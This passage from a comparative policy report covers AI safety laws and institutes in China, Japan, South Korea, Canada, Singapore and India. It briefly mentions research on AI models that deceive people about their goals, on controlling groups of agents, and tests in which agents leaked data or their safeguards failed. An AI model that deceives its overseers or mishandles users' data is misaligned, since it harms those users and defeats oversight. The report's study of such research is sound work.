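Warnings about frontier models became more frequent at the same time. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, had held a study session on AI, and the official account included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges". The leaders asked for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. All three are in the 2026 framework's principle on preventing loss of control, so the committee was probably following the Politburo's instruction. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China* (Wagner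 and Lindblad, 2026) reported that the AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks.

Binding law has moved more slowly. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes them as supporting AI while expanding enforcement. But China still had no single national AI law in November, when the state planning commission discussed speeding up basic, comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Several groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts, including a short law of principles from Nanjing University that would leave the details to later regulations.

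China acted faster abroad than at home. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on November 6, 2026, China's legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. The September framework had already named the organisation as a platform for international work on safety.

### Control, growth or rivalry?

Scholars disagree about why China made these rules. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness, the party's concern for its own survival and tension with other great powers make this framing persuasive. Zeng warns that this framing could push the country towards an inward-looking nationalism that would damage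 its AI industry.

On this account, security framing can be a tool of industrial policy. A provincial official who hears that national strength depends on AI has a good reason to fund a research park. A researcher who classifies plans by their wording alone will record the security language but miss how it helps the industry grow.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, makes a similar argument about the rules on generative AI. In this account, ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials afraid of losing ground to the United States and of ideas that might threaten the regime, and they responded with regulation to keep order at home. This is plausible for the 2023 rules, but it cannot explain the earlier ones, because the regulator signed the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the recommendation rules almost a year earlier.

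Sheehan argues that Xi Jinping and other leaders set the general direction of such rules, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers argued over the contents, often borrowing ideas from abroad. This account disputes the common belief that party leaders simply hand the rules down. The evidence is good for particular provisions, such as the protection of couriers, because Sheehan traces the idea from a magazine to a regulation. It does less to challenge the view that political control was the motive, because in both cases Sheehan examines, the work began with the party's concern about online content and outsiders widened it afterwards.

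Chatham House calls China's approach security-driven and focused on regime stability, public safety and control over data and models. That describes the content tests well but not the retreat from the stricter draft of 2023. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that control and growth have alternated as priorities since 2017, depending on how Chinese leaders judged the economy and the country's technological position. This could explain both the tests and the retreat. If they are right, we would expect officials to loosen the rules when they feel behind and tighten them when they feel confident. The events of 2023 fit this pattern. The companion rules of 2026 fit it less clearly, since regulators relaxed some provisions and tightened others in the same text.

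Rivalry with the United States is more evident in China's plans and its complaints about chips than in its filing system. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu (2025) describes a "regulatory arms race" between the two countries, but also writes that Chinese local governments play a pivotal role in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy. Their role makes a single national motive less likely.

The 2017 plan does little to explain why the tests cover what they do. The State Council had asked for evaluation and for a first set of AI laws by 2025, and regulators produced binding rules and compulsory assessments by then. But it had put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of the plan and told officials to look first at jobs. The rules came instead from the internet regulator, which reused parts of its older rules on online content and looked first at what people could read. This is better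 evidence that an existing agency shaped the rules than that the plan's framing did.

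## Why did Japan and South Korea, both planning for growth, write different safety laws?

Comparing Japan and South Korea helps isolate the effect of framing because they are alike in many other ways. Both are rich democracies and American allies that took part in the AI safety summits and published plans about growth. Their parliaments passed general AI laws five months apart, South Korea's in December 2024 and Japan's in May 2025. Yet South Korean officials can inspect a company and order it to stop breaking the rules, while Japanese officials can only advise it.

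### Were the plans really alike?

Japan's government published its Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy in March 2017. It named three fields where companies and researchers should apply AI first: productivity, health and care, and mobility. The 2019 strategy, subtitled "AI for Everyone", aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive and to train about 250,000 people a year to use AI in their own fields. A 2022 update added plans to use AI to help prepare for pandemics and large disasters.

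South Korea's national strategy followed in December 2019 with the slogan "Toward AI World Leader beyond IT". The government hoped to gain up to 455 trillion won (roughly $390 billion at the time) in economic benefits by 2030 and to rank third in the world in digital competitiveness. In September 2024, shortly before the country got its safety institute and AI law, the government set a goal of making it one of the top three AI powers.

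Economic framing dominates in both countries' plans under the harm test, so the comparison is fair. The Korean plans emphasize rank more than the Japanese plans do, and a strict coder might count some of this as strategic competition. But the rankings were mostly economic, and the stated harm from failure was lost growth, not exposure to an enemy.

The plans differed more in what they led officials to do next than in their language about growth, and those next steps were a better guide to the later laws. The law firm Hwawoo's *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024) traces a path from the Korean strategy of 2019 to a December 2020 roadmap for reforming AI law and regulation. Korean members of parliament began proposing AI bills that year. Japan had instead adopted non-binding social principles for AI in March 2019.

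### Two institutes inside existing agencies

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that gives cybersecurity advice and runs examinations for computer engineers. South Korea opened its own in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, six months after hosting the second AI safety summit.

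| | Japan's institute | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Since February 2024 | Since November 2024 |
| Department | Economy, Trade and Industry, through the promotion agency | Science and ICT, through the state laboratory |
| Risks covered | Harmful or false output, bias, privacy, security, dangerous uses | Technical faults, misuse, loss of control |
| Powers | None | None of its own; the ministry can inspect companies and give orders |
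| Publications | Guides to evaluating models and to attacking them in order to find weaknesses | Research and evaluation methods |

The departments involved and the lack of powers match economic framing, as they did with the first British and American institutes. Japan's list of risks also fits quite well, since it includes unfairness and privacy breaches as well as misuse, but Japan's early start fits less well.

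South Korea's safety institute has a firmer legal position than Japan's. Article 12 of the Korean law covers the institute, and when the law passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the institute among the bodies that would implement it. Japan's law does not mention its institute. However, the Korean law cannot explain why South Korea has an institute, because the institute opened a month before parliament voted.

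### The laws, clause by clause

Japan's law is short and mostly about promoting AI. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) gives its purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy. Parliament acknowledged that AI could make crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement easier, and required the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The government must also study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and may then give companies guidance and advice.

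Article 7 contains the main duty for business. Companies that develop AI products or use AI in their work "must cooperate" with government measures, but there is no penalty for refusing. Under the same article, they are also to try to create new industries by actively using AI. Citizens are to take an interest in the technology. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that many of the provisions are addressed to national and local governments.

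South Korea's law also has a partly economic purpose. Its first article includes "strengthening national competitiveness" alongside human rights and dignity, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). But the law, usually called the AI Basic Act, also contains duties that the ministry can enforce. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* covers these duties article by article.

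| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users about AI | No specific duty | Notice that a service uses AI; labels on generated content (Article 31) |
| Very large models | No specific duty | Find, assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; send the results to the ministry (Article 32) |
| Uses that affect lives or rights | No specific duty | Risk plan, explanations, user protection, human oversight and records (Article 34) |
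| Investigation | Government studies harmful cases and gives advice (Article 16) | On-site inspections, demands for data, orders to stop (Article 40) |
| Penalty for companies | None | Fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000 (Article 43) |

Article 34 applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and that operate in listed fields. These include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, hiring, lending and the grading of schoolchildren. Companies must work out in advance whether their systems qualify, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. The law only encourages them to assess the effects on people's rights, but public agencies must give priority to assessed products when buying, which gives companies a financial reason to do the assessment.

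The fines are weaker than they first appear. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists three offences that carry a fine: failing to tell users that a service relies on AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea when a foreign company is required to have one, and disobeying a ministry order. A developer that ignored the duties for very large models could be fined only after it also disobeyed an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is about 2,000 times South Korea's.

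The basic principles of the Japanese law describe AI as important for national security. The Korean law's purpose clause does not mention national security, and the law exempts systems used only for defence or security. Yet Japan's law is the weaker of the two. One phrase is too little to count as threat framing, but the Japanese example shows that security language in a law does not necessarily come with any powers.

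### Which models does the Korean threshold catch?

The ministry's decree set the threshold for very large models at 10²⁶ calculations over a model's entire training, the same number as in President Biden's 2023 order.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate which models exceed the threshold. The number of calculations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

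6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta's model reached 38 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold for training compute. Korean models are much further below it. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion for each token, and only those count in the compute formula. The company would need to train it on about 500 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than 30 times as many as Meta used.

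Some American models had probably passed the threshold before the law took effect. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Yet *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed in January 2026 that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria.

The two claims are compatible because a large number of training calculations isn't enough to make the duties apply. Digital Today explains that a model must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a sufficiently high level of risk. Developers rarely publish their training figures, but the best American models of December 2026 have very likely passed the calculation test. Whether the duties apply to them depends on the other two tests, which leave officials much more room for judgment.

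Officials' description of these duties as the first of their kind in the world is hard to accept, because the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, at a threshold ten times lower.

### The laws in 2026

South Korea's law took effect on January 22, 2026, with a grace period of at least a year. The US International Trade Administration describes an approach of "minimum regulation", in which the ministry generally puts off investigations and fines unless AI has caused serious harm, such as a death or a human rights violation. The ministry also runs a help desk for companies. Some companies wanted the duties themselves suspended, but *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused, so the duties are still legally binding during the grace period.

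The ministry also interpreted the duties narrowly. In January it judged that no service in the country counted as high-impact, although hiring and lending are on the law's list. The decree excludes systems if a person takes part in the final decision. That exclusion could cover a bank's system even if an employee approves nearly every recommendation it makes.

Companies were still unsure about the law's boundaries in November. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports on a seminar where the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it might conclude that the law doesn't apply and that it need not tell applicants about the system. Applicants could then hardly challenge the result, because they wouldn't know that AI had assessed them. Kang rejected this reading of the law but wanted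 the government to rule it out.

South Korea's parliament has already amended the law, mostly to add support. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, an amendment passed in December 2025, before the law took effect, provided a legal basis for AI research institutes and renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the new name as a shift from oversight to growth. Further provisions took effect in July 2026. Public agencies now have to consider AI products first when making purchases, and the state supports people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

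Threat framing became more common in parliament that summer. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine proposed amendments between June 22 and August 3. One, from the conservative member Kim Sung-won and colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Other members proposed limits on what AI agents may do, or protection for workers whose tasks an algorithm assigns. Some proposals would loosen the law, for example by exempting simple photo editing from the labelling rules.

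The government's priorities changed less. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls for South Korea to slow down, arguing that a country still catching up was in a different position from the leaders. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (Park, 2026) quotes him as also wanting brakes that work. The ministry's budget plans for 2027 suggest that it valued performance far more than safety. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (Park, 2026) reports more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1.

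On November 6 the renamed committee adopted principles for future AI laws (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security, and should clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. But they should legislate quickly if AI misuse endangers lives or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it. The committee had reason to want order, because in about 29 months legislators had proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI.

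Japan has had less to enforce than South Korea. Its law took full effect on September 1, 2025, according to the OECD, and the government then wrote the basic plan that the law requires. The plan's first principle is to promote innovation while reducing risks. The official English text of the law, dated January 2026, contains no amendments. The law requires the government to review it in light of international trends but sets no deadline.

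A scandal over the chatbot Grok in January 2026 gives some idea of how the two approaches work in practice. Users were making sexual images from ordinary photographs of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that hosts Grok, to prevent this, but the AI law let it do little more than ask. South Korea's AI law would have helped the victims only slightly. Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that it would have required a watermark on the images and allowed a fine of about $20,000 for leaving it off. South Korea's sexual violence laws offer stronger protection, including prison terms for making such images with intent to distribute them.

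### How the laws came to differ

Japan could have written a stricter law under the same growth plans, so economic framing cannot by itself explain why it chose a milder one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that in early 2024 the government signalled a preference for strong regulation. A team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed that the state designate the largest models and require their developers to test them and report on the risks, with penalties for failing to comply. A year later the Cabinet chose a promotion law with none of these measures.

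Who drafted the law probably mattered more. The Japanese Cabinet submitted the bill on February 28, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*, and the upper house passed it three months later. Ministries and the governing parties normally settle their differences over Cabinet bills before parliament sees them, so a ministry or industry that dislikes a duty has an early chance to get it removed. President Trump had also just revoked Biden's order, so a Japanese minister could no longer argue that binding duties would keep the country in step with the United States.

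The South Korean law came from members of parliament. They introduced a comprehensive bill in 2021, but neither it nor the other early proposals passed before the April 2024 election. Members of the new parliament introduced new bills, and a committee merged 19 of them that November. Shin & Kim count 12 from opposition members, five from the ruling party and two from both sides. When merging bills, it is easier to include everyone's main concerns than to choose between them. Lawmakers say that 80 to 90 percent of the law promotes industry, and the duties make up much of the rest.

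South Korea's parliament approved the AI Framework Act on December 26, 2024, three weeks after President Yoon declared martial law and 12 days after members impeached him. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, describes overwhelming support from both parties despite the turmoil. The law offered something to nearly everyone, which perhaps made it one of the few things the parties could still agree on. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the science ministry, later said, "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

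Public scandals gave Korean legislators a reason to act. In 2021 a company suspended its chatbot Iluda within two weeks of launch because of abusive language, and in 2024 users of the messaging service Telegram used AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls. These cases help explain the labelling rules but not the provision based on 10²⁶ calculations, which, like several others, more likely came from abroad. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, finds articles in the law similar to those in the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill. Public concern also can't fully explain why the two countries' laws differ, because Japan's Cabinet Office cited citizens' worries as a reason for its much milder law.

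The ministries' interests differed too. South Korea's science ministry gained new programmes to run and the power to enforce the safety duties. In Japan, a headquarters made up of the whole Cabinet took on overall coordination, and no ministry received an enforcement power that it might have wanted to defend. The South Korean officials who would investigate an AI company must also help it grow, which is an obvious weakness of that arrangement.

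South Korean companies had more success with the decree than with the law, getting the grace period but failing to have the duties removed. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. At least one member of parliament had proposed a delay until 2029. Civil society groups objected that the draft decree left the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned that it would damage competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

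Economic framing is therefore much more consistent with the enforcement of the Korean law than with its text. The plans gave little hint that parliament would adopt compulsory duties for large models, but one might well expect a ministry devoted to growth to interpret those duties narrowly and postpone the fines. Lobbying also pushed toward this result and could have produced it under any framing. The grace period could end in January 2027, and the ministry will then have to decide whether to inspect anyone. It has said it may extend the period, depending on international standards and the state of the market.

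## What did Canada, Singapore and India build from plans for research and growth?

Canada, Singapore and India also published plans with little about rivals or weapons, and by January 2025 each had founded or announced an AI safety institute. Singapore comes close to what one might expect from such governments, which is to fund tests that help companies sell AI and leave catastrophic risks to countries that see AI as a danger. Canada has spent much of its money on research, including some on how people could lose control of AI. India has relied mainly on projects at universities and other partners.

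### Canada's research strategy and the law that failed

In March 2017 the Canadian government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a charity that funds research, to run the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. CIFAR used the money to recruit professors, train students and build up three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The main worry was the economic harm of researchers leaving for jobs abroad. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* describes the first phase as focused on research and talent. A second phase, from 2022, continued this work and added money for commercial use and technical standards.

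In June 2022 ministers also introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater, for the most serious offences. Critics objected that the government had left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations and that the minister for industry would both promote and police AI. The bill was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, which ended the bill. South Korea's parliament had passed its own AI law 11 days earlier, during a much worse political crisis. Timing, as well as the growth plan, therefore helps explain why Canada has no binding duties, although the next government did not bring the bill back.

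### An institute run through existing researchers

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, while the bill was still pending. It had C$50 million over five years, about 2 percent of the C$2.4 billion AI package in that year's budget. The institute is part of the industry department, the National Research Council carries out projects for the government, and CIFAR funds outside researchers (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The Logic pointed out that CIFAR already ran the national AI strategy. CIFAR received C$27 million for the safety programme, more than half of the institute's original budget, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

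The industry minister's statement at the launch called the new body the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", three months before Britain adopted the word "security". The name was probably translated from French, in which *sécurité* means both safety and security, as *anquan* does in Chinese. The risks the government named at the launch were disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (2024) questioned whether the institute would prioritize the most serious risks of future systems.

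Its early spending partly supports that doubt. CIFAR put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025. According to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, ten received C$100,000 each, which leaves about C$1.4 million for the other two. Those two deal with AI-generated material in the justice system and with models that work badly for speakers of some dialects. These are real problems but have little to do with catastrophe. The ten smaller projects were more varied and included one by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on the hidden reasons behind a language model's decisions.

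Loss of control became more prominent in February 2026, when CIFAR funded four projects under the British institute's Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In one, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for provable ways to control groups of AI agents. In another, Linglong Kong is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has learned to deceive people about its goals, or whether developers need stronger safeguards.

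Bei Jiang is studying model failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in every million answers, testers who check 10,000 answers have about a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure, but a service that uses the model to give 100 million answers a day would fail about 100 times a day. Jiang wants to adapt the statistics of rare events to estimate how often such failures happen, so that officials could compare models or set a limit on the failure rate.

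Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, justified the funding partly as a way of building "long-term economic resilience", although none of this work resembles a service for companies that want to reassure their customers. Canada, like Britain, paid for research into a threat and defended it in economic terms.

### What Canada tested, and what it could not demand

The institute's work for the government is closer to ordinary testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, reports 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, robots and autonomous agents. It also mentions an agreement with Cohere, Canada's main developer of large models, and Canadian work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu for multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain.

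The international network of institutes tested AI agents in its third exercise. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*. The UK AI Security Institute reports that safeguards held in about 40 percent of the English tests, slightly better than in other languages overall. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In an earlier exercise that tested models only in conversation, the highest rates were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

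In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the aftermath tested the institute's powers. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. In April, Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported Solomon as saying that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report. Later that month, Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* described the institute as still working with the company to get access. The institute had to negotiate for the documents because it had no legal power to demand them.

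### Canada's plan for adoption

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national plan on June 4, 2026, that focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) reports that 12 percent of businesses use AI to produce goods or services, and sets a target of 60 percent by 2034. The government also hopes for up to 250,000 new jobs.

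The Canadian government blames low adoption of AI partly on low trust. Canada came 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians considered AI a threat to humanity. The government therefore includes safety in the remedy, writing in its strategy that "Trust is not a brake on innovation". It promised the institute another C$50 million to track new risks, do research and evaluate models openly, and a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, pointed out how little the strategy specified about safety.

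Economic framing dominates under the coding rule, though by a smaller margin than in 2017. Three of the strategy's six pillars (skills, adoption and growing Canadian companies) are mainly economic, and a fourth covers protecting people and democracy. The other two, on sovereign infrastructure and alliances, are ambiguous because officials fear dependence on foreign powers as well as lost business. Economic aims would still outnumber strategic ones if both were coded as strategic competition.

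### Singapore turns trust into a product

Singapore built its 2019 strategy around five projects in freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance. Only the border project had much to do with security, and officials also wanted it to shorten queues. In December 2023 the government replaced these projects with a wider programme of 15 actions, titled "AI for the Public Good", and aimed to roughly triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000. It now described AI as a necessity instead of an opportunity. One action was to raise the country's baseline AI security and resilience. Both plans combine growth with better public services, and threat framing is a small part of each.

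Singapore released AI Verify, its main testing tool, in May 2022, between the two plans. The tool came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry. A company runs the software on its own computers, with its own model and data. For a model that screens job applicants, the software could measure whether error rates differ between men and women, which details most affect the result, and how much a small change to the input alters the result. Staff also answer questions about things the software cannot measure, such as who is responsible for mistakes. The company then receives a report it can show to customers or investors.

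AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not certify that a system is safe. This is sensible for a general tool, since a bank and a hospital may reasonably accept different error rates, but it also means a company can get poor results and still sell the product. In 2023 IMDA made the software free for anyone to use and modify, and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. The foundation added Moonshot, a tool for testing large language models, in 2024.

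Singapore's government set up its safety institute later, in May 2024, by giving the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had founded two years earlier with S$50 million. Singapore AISI's *About us* describes the centre as leading the country's research on trust technologies, including AI safety. The centre works with IMDA, so its research stays close to the agency that promotes the industry.

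Singapore has since tried to create a market for AI testing. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that a "sandbox" for testing companies' AI products under official guidance had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors. In May 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme to accredit private testing companies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation charges no fee. The Edge Singapore quotes Teo as saying that companies ask "who can I trust as a tester?"

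The economic purpose is explicit in AseanTechSec's *Singapore announces new AI partnerships and robotics testbed at ATxSummit 2026* (2026), which links such work to a government committee's recommendation that Singapore become a "trusted hub" for developing, testing and deploying AI. A company might choose Singapore because its tests are credible.

The institute's own tests serve a similar need. With South Korea's institute, it gave AI agents 12 realistic office tasks, without trying to trick them, and checked both whether they finished the work and whether they mishandled data. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (2026) lists onboarding employees, handling refunds and scheduling meetings among the tasks. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents could complete a task and still handle its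 data badly. For example, an agent might set up a new employee's accounts correctly but send the person's salary details to the whole team, a fault that a company would miss if it checked only whether the accounts worked.

### India's network without a central laboratory

The government think tank NITI Aayog published India's AI strategy in 2018 with the slogan "AI for All". It chose health, agriculture, education, cities and transport as the fields where AI could do the most good, and presented India as a place to develop solutions for other developing countries. Like Singapore's plans, the strategy linked growth to public services and had little to do with security.

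The IndiaAI Mission followed in March 2024, with about 10,370 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for computing power, start-ups, data and training. The original budget set aside about 20 crore rupees, or 0.2 percent, for "safe and trusted AI". Canada gave its safety institute ten times that share of its AI package.

IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, along with access to more than 18,000 advanced chips. The institute follows a "hub and spoke" model, in which the IndiaAI mission coordinates universities, research centres and companies that take up projects. This is cheaper than building a laboratory and lets the government use experts already working across the country. But nobody outside the hub has examining the newest models as their main job, and professors on two-year grants cannot easily respond to new releases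 at short notice.

The government described the institute's role in more detail in November 2025. The foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists threats to national security alongside deepfakes, misinformation and biased algorithms, and the main text includes loss of control among the risks. However, one of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint". According to The AI Track's *India AI Governance Guidelines Released Ahead of 2026 Global Summit*, a governance group coordinates policy, an expert committee advises it and the safety institute provides technical oversight. The guidelines are not legally enforceable.

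India has enforceable rules for online platforms. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reports that platforms must act against misinformation and deepfakes and can be prosecuted if they fail in their legal duties. As in China, these rules grew out of internet regulation rather than the AI plan, but unlike China's, they do not require chatbots to be tested.

The same magazine reported eight projects on responsible AI in March 2026. In one of them, the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi is working with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, on tools to assess fairness. Under the centre's voluntary standard from 2023, testers judge how much harm bias could do, choose measures and limits, and then test the system. If a lender's model approves 60 of 100 qualified men and 45 of 100 equally qualified women, the ratio of the approval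 rates is 0.75. The model would fail if the testers had set the minimum ratio at 0.8, but pass if they had set it at 0.7. Choosing the limit before the test stops a company from picking one that its product happens to meet. The project is producing a method for others to apply, so it has no findings about frontier models to compare with the tests by Singapore and its partners.

### Do growth plans lead to testing services?

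| | Canada | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Since November 2024 | Since May 2024 | Announced January 2025 |
| Department | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | University centre, working with IMDA | Electronics and Information Technology, through the IndiaAI Mission |
| Risks covered | Fake content, bias, cyberattacks, unsafe agents, loss of control | Data leaks, fraud, cyberattacks, unsafe agents | Mainly bias, privacy, deepfakes and lack of transparency |
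| Powers | None | None | None |
| Publications | Funded research, joint tests, advice for evaluators | Joint tests, testing methods, research priorities | Tools and frameworks from partner projects |

The departments and powers match the economic column of the earlier predictions. The risks match it well in India, fairly well in Singapore and only partly in Canada.

Singapore supports the claim most clearly. The government planned for widespread use of AI, concluded that mistrust was an obstacle, and paid for tools, trial projects and accredited testers to remove it. AI Verify also came out six months before ChatGPT, so officials did not simply copy it from the safety institutes. But the makeup of Singapore's industry explains the focus on testing nearly as well. Singapore has no developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, and its companies mostly adapt models made elsewhere, so its best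 access is for testing finished products, whatever its plans contain.

Canada's record suggests that "growth" is too broad a category. The 2017 strategy treated discoveries as the source of growth, and the safety institute inherited its method of funding researchers. When the government turned to AI adoption in 2026, it announced a certification scheme much closer to Singapore's. This change is the closest thing to a before-and-after test among the three countries, but it is weak evidence because the 2026 strategy only promised the scheme and also gave the institute more money to look for emerging risks.

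The research on loss of control is the strongest evidence against the claim. It is small, since the C$1 million for the Alignment Project is about 4 percent of CIFAR's C$27 million, although some other projects are also relevant to the problem. But the government treated it as an intended part of the programme. CIFAR says its programme covers short-term and long-term risks of frontier AI, and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute lists systems that "hinder human oversight" among the dangers it was set up to understand.

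The most likely reason is that Canada already had the right researchers. Bengio had been warning about such systems from Montreal, and people able to study alignment worked at the institutes supported since 2017. The growth plan may thus have indirectly helped produce the research, by keeping in Canada some of the people who would later worry about the technology. Singapore has similarly brought in experts by invitation. In May 2026 it hosted more than 100 scientists and researchers from 13 countries, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The Singapore AISI says the resulting *Singapore Consensus* covers growing misuse and incidents, with particular attention to autonomous agents.

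### Canada's turn to security language

Of the three governments, Canada moved furthest towards security language in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, the government still presented alignment research alongside AI infrastructure, adoption and trust (Government of Canada, 2025). The June 2026 strategy was also mainly economic, but in it officials promised to protect critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems" and to favour technologies with both civilian and military uses.

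The change became much clearer that autumn. On September 21 Carney signed an international Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The next day BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Solomon was talking with other governments about a new international body. In October Solomon renewed a partnership with Britain, begun in 2024 as the "Science of AI Safety Partnership". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes plans to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In November Canada signed a declaration in which several companies accepted some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs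 international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The institute has changed little so far, even as the security language has grown stronger. It has the same name, remains in the same department and still lacks powers. The promise of new money came in June, under the adoption plan, so the stronger language of the autumn cannot explain it. The agreement with Britain could bring larger changes, since the two governments are to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Sharing through intelligence channels may also give Canadian officials better information about dangerous models but reduce how much they can publish.

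Singapore's institute moved from testing conversations to testing agents and took on fraud and cybersecurity, while ministers still mostly discussed trust. New products explain this shift better than a change in the government's framing does, because companies had begun giving AI systems access to their email and customer records.

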